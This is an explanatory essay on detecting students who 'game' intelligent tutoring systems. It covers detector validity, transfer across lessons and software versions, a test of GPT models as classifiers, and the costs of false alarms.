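The finding about planning is weaker than it looks. Those percentages correspond to about 8 of 39 clips and 21 of 78. The paper gives an odds ratio of 0.55 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.55, which is far too narrow for so few clips from ten people. A simple calculation from the counts, ignoring differences between students, gives an interval from about 0.3 to 1.8, so there may be no difference. The difference in taking in information is larger and remains clear under the same calculation. But a student who opens more hints has more text to read aloud, which could explain both that result and some of the extra words.

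The study gives some reason to doubt that gaming students have disengaged, but it doesn't show that they were learning chemistry. Its participants were volunteers who received a gift card and had a researcher listening, and Baker warns that gaming in a laboratory may differ from gaming in school. A colleague told him that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to. In the classrooms he observed, students typically stopped when the teacher told them to, then started again as soon as the teacher walked away. Starting again is better evidence of intent than anything in a log, because these students knew that the teacher disapproved.

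### The student or the software?

How often students game in one lesson is only modestly related to how often they game in another, whereas a settled wish to avoid learning should lead the same students to game whatever the lesson. Baker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between gaming in the scatterplot and geometry lessons, so gaming in one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

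Gaming can depend more on the lesson than on the student. Baker, Corbett and colleagues report in *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces* that in a middle-school tutor, the lesson explained 55% of the variance in gaming and the student 16%. In an algebra tutor, each explained 18%, so 21 lessons explained as much of the variance as 58 students.

To find out how lessons with more gaming differed from the rest, the team described each algebra lesson by 79 features, such as the reading level of the hints and the share of steps that were multiple-choice. They used a detector to identify gaming in about 1.2 million student actions. Gaming was more common in lessons that used the same number for two different things, gave hints about abstract principles, had toolbar icons with no obvious meaning, or did not make clear where to begin. It was less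 common in lessons whose problems included some text beyond the mathematics, and in lessons on solving equations. A model built from these features explained 56% of the variance in gaming between lessons.

There were only about 20 lessons, so some of the 79 features could correlate with the gaming rates by chance. The researchers reduced this risk by grouping the features into six factors, but one feature in the important group still had the opposite relationship to the one expected. Lessons whose hints mentioned a non-existent part of the screen appeared to have less gaming, which the researchers attributed to a single unusual lesson. The gaming rates also came from a detector, which may make mistakes. If unclear icons lead honest students to click around until something works, the detector may count that as gaming, and the lesson will appear to encourage more gaming than it does.

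Research on a physics tutor produced the opposite ranking. *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system* (Muldner, Burleson and colleagues, 2011) studied six college classes that used a tutor called Andes for homework and test preparation. Differences between students explained 50% of the variance in gaming, and differences between problems explained 19%. Together they explained 61%, less than the sum because the two overlap. The result surprised the researchers, so they repeated the comparison with high-school students using the algebra Cognitive Tutor, and again the student was the better predictor.

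Both findings can hold, because the share of variance that students or lessons explain depends on which students and tasks are in the data. Suppose students' personal tendencies shift the gaming rate with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and lessons shift it with a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 25 and 100, so lessons explain 80%. If the same students instead work on a homework set of similar problems, whose effects have a standard deviation of only 2, the variances are 25 and 4, and students explain 86%.

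The studies also measured different things. The 56% applies to differences between lesson averages, where differences between individual students largely cancel out. Muldner and colleagues compared problems within one physics tutor, and those problems probably differ less than whole lessons do. Neither figure measures how much of a student's gaming comes from the student's character.

An experiment can show more, because the researchers choose which students receive each design. In *Closing the Loop*, Baker planned one using a heavily gamed lesson on systems of equations. One version would stay as it was. A second would have fewer wholly abstract hints and a giant arrow to show the flow of the work. A third would include those changes and add some interesting text to the problems.

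*Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments* (Hao, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) compared three kinds of feedback in an experiment with 46 students. The students could submit code as often as they liked and received automatic feedback each time. One group saw only which tests had failed, a second also saw the expected and actual outputs, and a third saw all of this plus hints. The first group submitted much more often, especially in the last three days before a deadline. Based only on the log, these students seemed to be abusing unlimited feedback.

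But these students also scored lowest, averaging 70, 64 and 80 out of 100 on the three assignments, while the other groups averaged between 84 and 95. Hao and colleagues argue that the students kept submitting because the feedback told them too little. Low scores don't rule out gaming, since students who game also tend to do badly. A stronger reason to attribute the extra submissions to the feedback is that the researchers divided the students at random, so differences in character probably don't explain them. Nobody interviewed the students, so their intentions remain uncertain.

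### A validated detector in a new algebra tutor

In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues applied the 13 expert rules, which had done well in earlier comparisons of detectors, to a different algebra tutor. Their first data set came from 129 students in autumn 2019. The rules flagged 18% of the average student's actions, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies of other mathematics tutors.

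The share of a student's actions that were flagged had almost no correlation with how much the student learned (Spearman's rho, which compares ranks, was −0.02). The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved, so a student who rose from 40% to 70% had a gain of 0.5 (30 of a possible 60 points).

Students in this tutor translated between stories and algebra in four formats. In the text format they typed an expression into a box, and in the table format they filled in a table step by step. In the menu format they chose a description for each part of an equation from a drop-down list, and in the flipped-menu format they typed the part that matched a description. Flags were especially common in the menu format, where the average rate per skill ranged from 11% to 20%. Trying an option there takes one click, so a student who is working honestly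 may well try several. The 13 rules do not adjust for this.

The order of the lessons made the flags more misleading. The experiment compared the original tutor with a redesigned one. In the original, students had to master all the table problems before they reached the menu problems. Stronger students got there sooner, so they spent more of their time on the format that attracts flags. In that version, students with more flags had higher post-test scores, so a teacher using the flags to find struggling students would have picked out some of the best in the class.

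In a later case study, the team examined one student who had many flags and a large learning gain. On a menu problem about the expression (3/5)x + 50, she began with the two easiest parts, 3/5 and 50, and got both right. For (3/5)x she waited 17 seconds and chose a wrong but related description, then tried another eight seconds later. She moved to x, made two more errors after pauses of 11 and 12 seconds, and then jumped to the full expression and got it right. The rules flagged the last five of these seven actions. The researchers chose her as a clear example of productive behaviour, so this doesn't show how common such cases are. But her pauses and her decision to start with the easy parts look much more like problem-solving than avoidance.

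### Adjusting a student's flags for the task

The remedy that Huang and colleagues proposed borrows from item response theory, a method for scoring tests. That method takes the difficulty of questions into account, so a student who answers hard ones correctly gets a higher ability estimate than a student who answers only easy ones. Their model similarly counts a flag for more if it comes on a task where flags are rare. It is a mixed model, meaning that it estimates general effects, such as that of the task format, together with a separate tendency for each student:

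log odds of a flag = student's tendency + format + pre-test score + practice + (pre-test score × format) + (practice × format)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag. Practice is the number of problems in that format the student has seen. The products let the effects of prior knowledge and practice differ between formats. In the 2019 data, for example, weaker students got more flags in the two menu formats. Flags in the table format fell quickly with practice, perhaps because students were unsure at first how to fill in the table.

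For a student with an average tendency, pre-test score and amount of practice, the fitted values give these chances:

| Format | Log odds | Chance that an action gets a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Table | −3.59 | 3% |
| Text | −2.09 | 11% |
| Flipped menu | −2.00 | 12% |
| Menu | −0.97 | 27% |

Take two imaginary students, Maya and Leo, who each have 200 actions and 36 flags. Their flag rates are the same, 18%. Maya did 120 actions on menus and 80 on tables. An average student with that mix would have about 35 flags (120 × 0.275 + 80 × 0.027), so Maya's behaviour is normal for her tasks. Leo did 40 actions on menus and 160 on tables, where an average student would have only about 15. To account for his 36 flags, his tendency has to be about 1.2 on the log-odds scale. The model expresses the final result as odds, so Leo scores about 3.4 and Maya about 1.0. On any given task, Leo's odds of a flag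 are more than three times an average student's. (The real model would pull his score slightly towards the average, as it does with every student.)

The team compared the raw flag rate and the adjusted tendency in nine contexts. These covered each version of the tutor separately and both versions together, in each of three experiments. A useful measure of gaming should correlate negatively with learning gain.

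| Experiment and version | Students | Raw flag rate | Adjusted tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019, both | 129 | −0.02 (p = 0.86) | −0.18 (p = 0.04) |
| Original | 69 | 0.14 (p = 0.25) | −0.02 (p = 0.86) |
| Redesigned | 60 | −0.29 (p = 0.02) | −0.41 (p < 0.01) |
| Spring 2020, both | 222 | −0.04 (p = 0.55) | −0.20 (p < 0.01) |
| Original | 106 | 0.16 (p = 0.10) | −0.19 (p = 0.05) |
| Redesigned | 116 | −0.13 (p = 0.17) | −0.21 (p = 0.02) |
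| Autumn 2021, both | 99 | −0.29 (p < 0.01) | −0.36 (p < 0.01) |
| Original | 46 | 0.00 (p = 0.98) | −0.20 (p = 0.18) |
| Redesigned | 53 | −0.52 (p < 0.01) | −0.48 (p < 0.01) |

The adjusted tendency met the researchers' standard, a negative correlation with p below 0.10, in seven of the nine contexts, and the raw rate met it in three. The nine contexts are not independent, because three of them pool the other six. Among the six separate groups of students, the adjusted tendency met the standard in four and the raw rate in two.

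The first experiment is weak evidence for the adjustment because Huang and colleagues used its data to build the model, adding factors until the correlation with learning was strong enough. With format as the only factor, the correlation was −0.07. The two later experiments are a fairer test because the team fitted the same formula to new students. They show a modest improvement, but a correlation of −0.20 leaves about 96% of the variation in learning unexplained, so a high adjusted tendency is still a poor basis for judging one student.

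The team also checked each of the 13 rules within each format and found that the same pattern could be associated with better learning in one format and worse learning in another. When they dropped the rules associated with better learning in the original version of the tutor, the correlation in that version moved from −0.02 to −0.23. Some improvement was inevitable, because they chose which rules to drop based on how those rules related to learning in the same students.

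Raw flags could also have misled anyone judging the redesign. By that measure, the new version appeared to increase gaming in 2019 and reduce it in 2020. The adjusted measure showed no significant difference in either year. The raw differences probably came from the share of actions in the two menu formats, which was slightly higher in the new version in 2019 (44% against 38%) and far lower in 2020 (6% against 31%).

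After the adjustment, students who gamed more than others on one kind of task also tended to do so on other kinds, as Muldner and colleagues would expect. In a later analysis, the team randomly divided the formats each student had met into two halves and measured gaming separately in each. The adjusted tendencies in the two halves were positively correlated in all three experiments. The raw flag rates were not positively correlated in any of them, and in 2019 their correlation was −0.20.

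It is less clear whether this tendency is a wish to avoid learning. Huang and colleagues compared it with students' answers to a survey at the start of each experiment. It had no significant correlation with interest in mathematics in any group (the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.04). The only consistent link was with students' confidence in their mathematical ability. Students with less confidence gamed more, but only in the redesigned tutor. The question is still open, because an earlier study by Dang and Koedinger found strong links with several kinds of motivation after adjusting for the section of the curriculum. A lack of confidence would suggest a different response from the teacher than a lack of interest.

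### Grades, degree subjects and careers

Students who game more at school also tend to have worse results later on. Zhang and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that these students had lower grades, learned less and were less likely to enrol in majors related to STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The studies behind such statements include one from 2013 by San Pedro and colleagues on college enrolment and one from 2020 by Almeda and Baker on STEM careers. Researchers have also used gaming detectors to help predict grades and dropout. A prediction can be useful even when the cause is unknown, just as a school can act on poor attendance before it knows why a pupil is absent.

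But several explanations would fit the same correlation. Students who game the tutor may practise less, stay weak at mathematics and so be unable to take a STEM degree. They may be weak at mathematics from the start, which leads them both to game the tutor and to choose other degrees. They may dislike the subject, in which case gaming is an early sign of a decision they would have made anyway. Or they may attend a school where lessons are confusing and results are poor. A detector could flag all these students, though only some of them are avoiding learning.

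Researchers can adjust for some of these factors. In the 2004 classroom study, gaming was still linked to post-test score after researchers adjusted for prior knowledge and general achievement. They could not adjust for factors nobody had measured, such as dislike of mathematics. A larger sample doesn't fix this problem. In the original version of the algebra tutor, the order of the lessons alone made flagged students look like better learners, and adding more students in the same lessons would only have made the false pattern look more certain.

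Research by Richey and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, comes closer to showing that gaming the software reduces learning. Students learned more with an educational game, and lower levels of gaming statistically accounted for the whole benefit. But students chose how much to game the software, so gaming may not have caused the difference. If they enjoyed the educational game more, enjoyment could have separately reduced their gaming and improved their learning.

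The difference affects what a tutor should do. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, an earlier paper by Baker's group, points out that designers can simply remove a behaviour that itself harms learning. If the behaviour is a symptom of a broader motivation problem, removing it may only hide that problem.

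## Do detectors still work with new lessons, new students and later software?

Researchers build a gaming detector from the logs of particular students using a particular version of a tutor. A school would use it on different students, often in other lessons and perhaps years later. Detectors have mostly worked on new students in the same lesson but have often failed in new lessons. In one test on a tutor's logs from 16 years after the original data, the methods that had been most accurate on the original data performed at or below chance.

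### New students in the same lesson

Baker and colleagues trained one detector on students who used the scatterplot lesson in 2003 and another on those who used it in 2004. They then tested each detector on the other year's students without refitting it. Both groups came from the same suburban middle schools, though the 2004 students gamed far more often.

The detectors had to separate students who gamed and learned poorly from students never seen gaming. A′ is the chance that a detector ranks a pair of students, one from each group, in the right order. The 2003 detector had an A′ of 0.85 on its own students and 0.76 on the 2004 students. The 2004 detector had an A′ of 0.92 on its own students and 0.77 on the 2003 students. A teacher could still use such a ranking to decide whom to check on first, but should expect more mistakes with new students than with the detector's own.

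A detector trained on both years scored 0.80 for the 2003 students and 0.86 for the 2004 students, higher than either single-year detector scored on unfamiliar students. But both scores are for years included in its training data, so they don't show how well it would have worked in 2005.

### New lessons in the same course

Transfer between lessons was much worse. Baker and colleagues compared the scatterplot lesson with a geometry lesson on the surface area of solids, using only the 2004 students. The two lessons were from the same course and followed the same teaching principles, and the observers noticed no real difference in how students gamed them. The table gives the A′ for the same task as before.

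| Trained on | Tested on scatterplots | Tested on geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplots | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Geometry | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Both lessons | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Neither 0.55 nor 0.53 was significantly better than guessing. A detector could therefore be excellent in one lesson and useless in the next.

The likely reason is that the same conduct leaves different traces in the log when the screen is different. Suppose a step in the scatterplot lesson has a pop-up menu with four options. A student who doesn't want to think can try them in turn, which the log records as up to three quick errors on a menu skill. In the geometry lesson, the same student has to find the surface area of a box measuring 3 by 4 by 5. The answer, 94, is hard to guess, so the student clicks through the hints and copies it. The log then contains several quick help requests and no errors. An observer would see the student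 racing through both steps without reading, but a detector that gives most weight to either menu errors or help requests would miss the gaming in one of the two lessons.

The sets of features that Baker and colleagues found most useful in the scatterplot and geometry lessons both involved errors and runs of quick actions. But the top six features from the scatterplot lesson had an average correlation of only 0.06 with gaming in the geometry lesson, and the top six from geometry averaged 0.09 in the scatterplot lesson.

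A detector trained on both the scatterplot and geometry lessons worked in both, but its A′ was only 0.54 on the 2003 students, who had used the same scatterplot lesson. The detector trained on the 2004 scatterplot data alone had reached 0.77 with those students, so adding the geometry data had made detection worse for them. Baker and colleagues called this surprising and did not explain it. The combined detector may have overfit to the 2004 students.

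Training on a wider variety of lessons seems to help detectors work with new ones. In *Generalizing Detection of Gaming the System Across a Tutoring Curriculum* (2006), Baker, Corbett and colleagues reported that detectors could transfer to new lessons without retraining. Training on several lessons improved transfer by more than the extra data alone would explain. This may be because a feature peculiar to one lesson, such as errors on menus, predicts poorly in the others and so gets little weight. The relevant test for a detector meant to cover a whole course is how well it works on a lesson left out of training. Baker describes this as potentially stronger evidence than leaving out students.

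### Other tutoring systems

Paquette and colleagues applied the four detectors developed for Cognitive Tutor Algebra, one made up of 13 expert rules and three hybrids, unchanged to two other tutors. One was the scatterplot lesson, which runs on the same platform as the algebra tutor and has similar hints and error messages. The other was ASSISTments, which has a different structure.

Two experts who had not labelled the algebra data supplied separate labels for the scatterplot clips. The original expert labelled 1,063 of a planned 2,000 ASSISTments clips before the replay software froze. The table gives the kappa between each detector and the human labels.

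| Data | Expert's rules | Pattern hybrid | Count hybrid | Combined hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Tutor Algebra | 0.330 | 0.477 | 0.332 | 0.457 |
| Scatterplots, first expert's labels | 0.459 | 0.440 | 0.345 | 0.430 |
| Scatterplots, second expert's labels | 0.479 | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.427 |
| Scatterplots, clips on which both agreed | 0.483 | 0.451 | 0.331 | 0.438 |
| ASSISTments, normal mix of clip lengths | 0.228 | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
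| ASSISTments, clips of 4 to 25 actions | 0.240 | 0.285 | 0.156 | 0.246 |
| ASSISTments, both samples | 0.256 | 0.248 | 0.173 | 0.235 |

The pattern hybrid performed much better than the rules on the algebra data, but it lost that lead in both of the other tutors. Its algorithm had picked the patterns that best matched the labels in the algebra tutor, and some of those patterns probably reflected that tutor more than gaming in general. Paquette and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about overfitting.

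The evidence that the rules outperform the hybrids in new systems is weaker. Each expert who coded the scatterplot data found only about 30 gaming clips, so a kappa of 0.46 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, and the gap between 0.459 and 0.440 is well within that error. The largest gap, 0.228 against 0.075, comes from a sample with only 18 gaming clips. When the two ASSISTments samples are pooled, the rules, the pattern hybrid and the combined hybrid perform almost equally.

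The combined hybrid's A′, which measures ranking, was 0.901 on the algebra data but 0.803 on the ASSISTments sample without short clips. On the normal mix of ASSISTments clips, its A′ was 0.892, almost as high as on the algebra data, even though its kappa was only 0.121. Most ASSISTments clips are too short to show a pattern of gaming, so a detector can get a high A′ on the normal mix largely by ranking short clips below long ones.

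Some of the rules also apply less often in ASSISTments. A Cognitive Tutor has several answer boxes open at once, so a student can type the same wrong number into one after another. ASSISTments starts with a single box, so the pattern "same answer, different context" has fewer chances to occur. *Variations of Gaming Behaviors Across Populations of Students and Across Learning Environments* (Paquette and Baker, 2017) counted how often each of the 13 patterns appeared among different groups of algebra students and in the three tutors. The patterns varied more between tutors than between student populations, including in how students used fast actions, similar answers and help requests. That fits the earlier finding that detectors worked better with new students than with new lessons.

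Because the rules had transferred well, Paquette and colleagues chose them for the detector they released publicly in 2018. They warned that nobody had yet validated the detector beyond Cognitive Tutors, ASSISTments and tutors made with the same toolkit. The rules did later go wrong on menu questions in a different algebra tutor.

### The same tutor 16 years later

A detector can also stop working in the tutor it was made for. Levin and colleagues call this detector rot, after "code rot", the way old programs break as the software around them changes. Unlike a broken program, which often stops running, a rotted detector keeps producing scores, and there may be no sign in the scores that they have become wrong.

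Levin and colleagues looked for it by training detectors on the labelled algebra data from 2005 and testing them on the 594 clips from 2021. For comparison, they trained and tested detectors within each period, always testing on different students from those used in training. Besides the decision tree, random forest and XGBoost, they tried a neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums. The table gives the AUC.

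| Method | 2005 detector on 2005 data | 2021 detector on 2021 data | 2005 detector on 2021 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.929 | 0.509 |
| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.921 | 0.333 |
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.716 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.879 | 0.398 |

The random forest and XGBoost performed best within each period. When trained on the old data and tested on the new, the random forest fell to chance and XGBoost fell far below chance. The decision tree, which was closest to the original detector, lost only 0.02, which could easily be random variation.

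An AUC below 0.5 means a detector tends to rank cases in the wrong order. When given one gaming clip and one innocent clip from 2021, the old XGBoost detector scored the innocent clip higher two times out of three. Reversing all its scores would raise the AUC to 0.667, but nobody could know to do this without new human labels.

Random noise pulls an AUC towards 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 normally means that some relationship in the data has reversed, which can happen when what a feature measures changes. In the 2005 data, known errors (those with a prepared message) may have been a sign of honest mistakes, and other errors a sign of guessing. Over the years, Carnegie Learning revised the list of known errors to include more of the others.

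In the taxi problem, a ride has a $4 charge plus $3 a mile, and the passenger has $25 to spend. A student who is guessing copies 4, 3 and 25 from the question and enters each as the distance. Suppose the old software had no message for these errors and the new software does. An imaginary detector scores each clip by subtracting the number of known errors, meaning those with a message, from the number of other errors. In the old log, the guesser has three other errors and scores 3. A struggling but honest student with two known errors and one other error scores −1, so the detector ranks the two correctly. In the new log, the guesser's three errors are all known, so the score is −3. The honest student still scores −1 and now ranks as more likely to be gaming, although neither student has done anything differently.

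Hints changed too. In 2005, a student could click through three hints in two seconds, as in the taxi clip. MATHia now makes students wait a few seconds before a second hint, with further short delays after that, so this pattern can no longer occur. The old software also treated any hint request on a first attempt as a wrong answer and lowered its estimate of the student's mastery. The new version does this only for the bottom-out hint. The same behavior can therefore produce different mastery estimates in the two versions, and the detector uses those estimates as features.

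The features each method relied on may partly explain the results. The XGBoost detector trained on the old data depended mainly on how the tutor had classified each entry, including as a known error or another kind of error. The old decision tree used a wider range of features, including whether the clip contained a first attempt at a step and the highest mastery estimate in the clip. Levin and colleagues suggest that the tree may have kept working because the meaning of a correct answer had changed less than the meaning of an error. But the tree also used known errors, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which changes caused the decline in performance. The screen layout and lesson content had also changed, and students in 2021 were more used to finding answers quickly online.

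### How much 31 gaming clips can show

Only 31 of the clips from 2021 contained gaming, so every AUC in the last two columns is uncertain. For the old detectors tested on the new data, a standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.61 to 0.82 for the decision tree, 0.40 to 0.61 for the random forest and 0.25 to 0.42 for XGBoost. The real uncertainty is greater, because the approximation treats the clips as independent and several may have come from the same student.

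Chance is therefore a poor explanation for XGBoost's much worse performance on the new data. The evidence that the decision tree still works is much weaker, since its true AUC could be 0.1 lower on the new data than on the old without this test detecting the drop. The test may also have been easier than real use, because Levin and colleagues recalculated the features for the old data to match the new ones. A detector left running since 2005 might also have to handle changes in the log format.

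Evidence from one tutor at two points in time doesn't establish that simple methods generally last longer, either. In *Knowledge Tracing Over Time*, Lee, Croteau and colleagues looked for the same problem in knowledge tracing, using ASSISTments data from 2018 to 2022. They compared the ordinary method with a more complex version that allows students to forget. On data collected after the COVID-19 pandemic began, ordinary models trained on earlier data had an AUC of 0.727, against 0.749 for those trained on data from the same period. The version with forgetting scored 0.742 and 0.770. Training on earlier data lowered its AUC slightly more (by 0.028, against 0.022), but it still scored higher than the ordinary method with either set of training data.

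This only mildly challenges the findings on gaming. Both versions of knowledge tracing are simpler than a random forest, and the gap was a few years instead of 16. Knowledge tracing also predicts whether an answer will be right, which the log records directly. Lee and colleagues mostly restricted the comparison to problem sets common in all four years, which should have made transfer easier.

### Accuracy now or robustness later

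On fresh data, the random forest beat the decision tree by 0.05 in 2005 and by 0.19 in 2021, but after 16 years without retraining, it was 0.21 behind. A company that regularly pays people to label new clips should probably use the forest, while one that expects to train its detector only once would be safer with the tree or the expert rules.

New labels may be more useful than many old ones. A random forest trained on the old data set's 18,737 labels reached only 0.509 on the 2021 clips. In cross-validation within the 2021 clips, each forest trained on only about 445 labelled clips, and the result was 0.929.

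Carnegie Learning's researchers now use a newer detector, a random forest. In *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior Associated with Gaming*, Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues applied it to 443 MATHia lessons that 3,361 Massachusetts students used in 2023–24. Detected gaming averaged 19% in lessons with a lot of reading and 15% in the others. Students may game more when there is more to read. But after the 2005 failures to transfer between lessons, it would be worth using human labels from both kinds of lesson to check whether the detector is equally accurate in each.

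Levin and colleagues recommend checking detectors more often if they were built with newer methods, though they say nobody yet knows how often is enough. They also suggest labelling clips from just before and just after a software change, to help separate its effect from slower changes in students. Such checks take a lot of labelling because gaming is rare. At a base rate of 5%, 600 clips yield only about 30 examples, and halving the width of the confidence intervals would take about 2,400 clips.

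## How often is a flag wrong, and who pays for the error?

Because gaming is rare in many tutors, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms, which harm honest students. Missed gaming mainly harms the student who skipped the practice.

### A test on 1,050 clips

Maier and Baker (2025), in *Can GPT Detect Gaming the System in Text Replays?*, gave text replays from ASSISTments to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They hoped to avoid building a new detector for every tutor, since a language model can apply a written description to unfamiliar material. Each prompt began with a definition of gaming, and some versions added ten gaming patterns from the earlier study of an expert coder. The prompt then gave six clips with human labels, three of them gaming, and a new clip for the model to judge.

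Human coders had found gaming in 59 of the 1,050 test clips. The best run came from GPT-3.5, using the patterns and without a request to explain its answers. It had a false-alarm rate of 20% and missed 39% of the gaming clips, which gives these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 36 | 23 | 59 |
| Not gaming | 198 | 793 | 991 |
| Total | 234 | 816 | 1,050 |

Precision was therefore 36 ÷ 234, or about 15%, so 11 out of every 13 flags were wrong. The flags were still better than chance, because a clip picked at random had only a 6% chance of showing gaming.

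The other runs missed fewer gaming clips but raised more false alarms. GPT-4's best run caught 42 of the 59 gaming clips but also flagged 293 clips that showed no gaming, for a precision of 13%. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the patterns and asked it to explain its answers, it caught 45 gaming clips and wrongly flagged 348 others.

Even these figures may slightly overstate the models' performance. Maier and Baker chose the number of examples in the prompt by testing several options on a subset that included all 59 gaming clips, so they partly tuned the prompt on the test data. The kappa of 0.171 also came from the best of several runs, and it fell to 0.137 when they slightly increased the randomness of the model's output. The 13 expert rules had reached a kappa of 0.256 on the same data. Maier and Baker suggest that the models had probably seen little text resembling a printed log during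 training.

Both models are several generations old, so the 15% is a poor guide to what a current model could do. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, tested the newer GPT-5 on a related task, scoring how strongly students resisted a chatbot's hints and guiding questions. Its scores for single exchanges correlated at 0.67 with human scores and matched them exactly 63% of the time. Two human judges matched each other 60% of the time, on a smaller set of conversations. This is encouraging, but a chat is much closer to ordinary text than a list of clicks and times. The results also don't include a false-alarm rate, so we can't work out the precision.

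### Precision for the older detectors

Papers on gaming detectors often give kappa or AUC but not precision. If we assume that a detector flags as many clips as the human coder did, we can convert one into the other:

precision = kappa + base rate × (1 − kappa)

The base rate in the algebra data is about 7%. If a detector flags as many clips as the coder did, the expert rules' kappa of 0.330 gives a precision of about 38%, and the pattern hybrid's kappa of 0.477 gives about 51%. For the rules in ASSISTments, the precision is 30%. A detector that flagged more clips than the coder did would usually have a lower precision.

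Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as gaming. Two experts labelled the scatterplot clips. If we treat one expert's labels as the detector's output and the other's as the truth, precision is only between 58% and 66%.

How often a flag is wrong depends as much on the base rate of gaming as on the detector. Zhang and colleagues report that many past studies found gaming in about 3–10% of cases, but that the rate is typically 20–40% in tutors designed like the chemistry tutor they studied. The table applies the error rates of the best GPT-3.5 run to 1,000 clips at different base rates.

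| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 | 194 | 9% |
| 10% | 61 | 180 | 25% |
| 20% | 122 | 160 | 43% |
| 33% | 201 | 134 | 60% |

The same detector's flags would be wrong nine times out of ten in one tutor and less than half the time in another. In practice, its error rates would probably change too, as they did when researchers moved other detectors to new lessons.

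Waiting for several flags on the same student doesn't help much. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, an honest student who produces 100 clips will get about 20 flags. A student who games in ten of 100 clips will get about 24, six from the gaming clips and 18 from the rest. Chance typically moves these totals by about four in either direction, so a teacher could hardly tell the two students apart. The false alarms may also cluster on certain students, such as those working on menu problems, and then an honest student could easily have the higher total.

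### When a doubtful flag is worth acting on

A flag that is probably wrong can still justify a response, if the response is mild enough. Let p be the probability that the student is gaming. Acting is a mistake if the student is honest, and not acting is a mistake if the student is gaming, so the expected costs are:

cost of acting = (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

cost of not acting = p × C(miss)

Acting is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when:

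p > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Suppose the response is a one-line prompt suggesting that the student reread the hint. Reading the prompt takes an honest student 10 seconds, while a student whose gaming is missed loses practice worth 90 seconds. The precision threshold is therefore 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 0.10, which GPT-3.5's flags would meet with a precision of 0.15. Acting on all 234 flags would waste 33 minutes of honest students' time and save practice worth 54 minutes.

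Suppose the response is a penalty, such as a lower mark for effort, and a school decides that wrongly penalising an honest student is nine times as bad as letting a gaming student keep the mark. The threshold is then 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.90. All the precision figures above are well below that, and so is the agreement between experts.

These figures are invented, and the rule assumes that acting on real gaming always recovers the lost practice. If the prompt works only half the time, it recovers 27 minutes and wastes 33. The threshold rises to 10 ÷ (10 + 45), or 0.18, and the same flags are no longer worth acting on. A tutor's designers therefore need to know how well a response works before they can say how accurate the detector has to be.

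They also need scores that are true probabilities. A detector trained on balanced data gives scores that fit a population in which half of all clips are gaming. If only 5% of clips are actually gaming, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of about 0.32. Someone who took the score at face value would penalize students who were probably honest.

### The tutor that objected to 72% of actions

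The Help Tutor shows that a plausible set of rules can flag far too many actions. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, describes it as an addition to the geometry Cognitive Tutor, meant to teach students to use help well. The Help Tutor compares each action with a model of good help-seeking and displays a message when the student departs from that model.

In 2004, before trying the Help Tutor with students, its designers ran the first version of the model, which had 57 rules, on existing logs. It classified 72% of all student actions as unproductive, and a working tutor with those rules could have flagged every one of them.

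Later papers sometimes present the 72% as a measure of gaming. Kobler and colleagues, for example, write that 72% of help-seeking in intelligent tutors "represents unproductive gaming". But the figure was the share of all actions, including ordinary attempts at an answer, that broke the rules, and the rules covered much more than gaming. They also flagged students who avoided help they seemed to need or acted too quickly. A student who keeps trying without opening a hint breaks the rules, but does the opposite of clicking through hints to the answer. The designers took the result partly as a sign that the model needed adjusting.

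*In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes one of the adjustments. Under the first model, students had to take their time before every attempt. In the logs, fast actions on steps a student had already mastered were associated with large learning gains, so the team changed the rules to allow them. In a later classroom study, the Help Tutor classified 17% of actions as errors, and students with more errors learned less (r = −0.42). The drop from the earlier 72% can't be credited entirely to better rules, because the students were different and some of them were receiving the tutor's messages.

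The measured rate of hint abuse also depends on how researchers count actions. LearnLab reports that students in one geometry unit abused hints on 36% of their actions, but the figure fell to 14% when researchers counted a burst of rapid hint requests as one action. Clicking through four hints can count as four errors or one, and a program that reacts to each click would interrupt the student four times for one decision.

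Even the rule that students should ask for help when they are stuck may cause false alarms. Roll, Baker and colleagues, in *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments*, followed 38 high-school students in the geometry tutor for two months and looked at how they did on later steps that needed the same skill. On steps where students knew little, repeated wrong attempts without help were associated with better learning than asking for help. This is a correlation in a small group, but a detector of systematic guessing tends to flag exactly this behaviour.

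### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can interrupt a student who is working well, add extra work, damage trust in the tutor and mislead the teacher. Researchers have measured little of this directly.

The time a wrongly flagged student loses to the interruption and extra work is the easiest harm to estimate, because designers know how long a message or an exercise takes. The effect on learning is harder to estimate, since an interruption could break a student's train of thought in the middle of a problem, but an extra exercise might teach the student something. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare wrongly flagged students with similar students who were not flagged. An average over everyone who received a message would mix the wrongly flagged students with those who were gaming the tutor.

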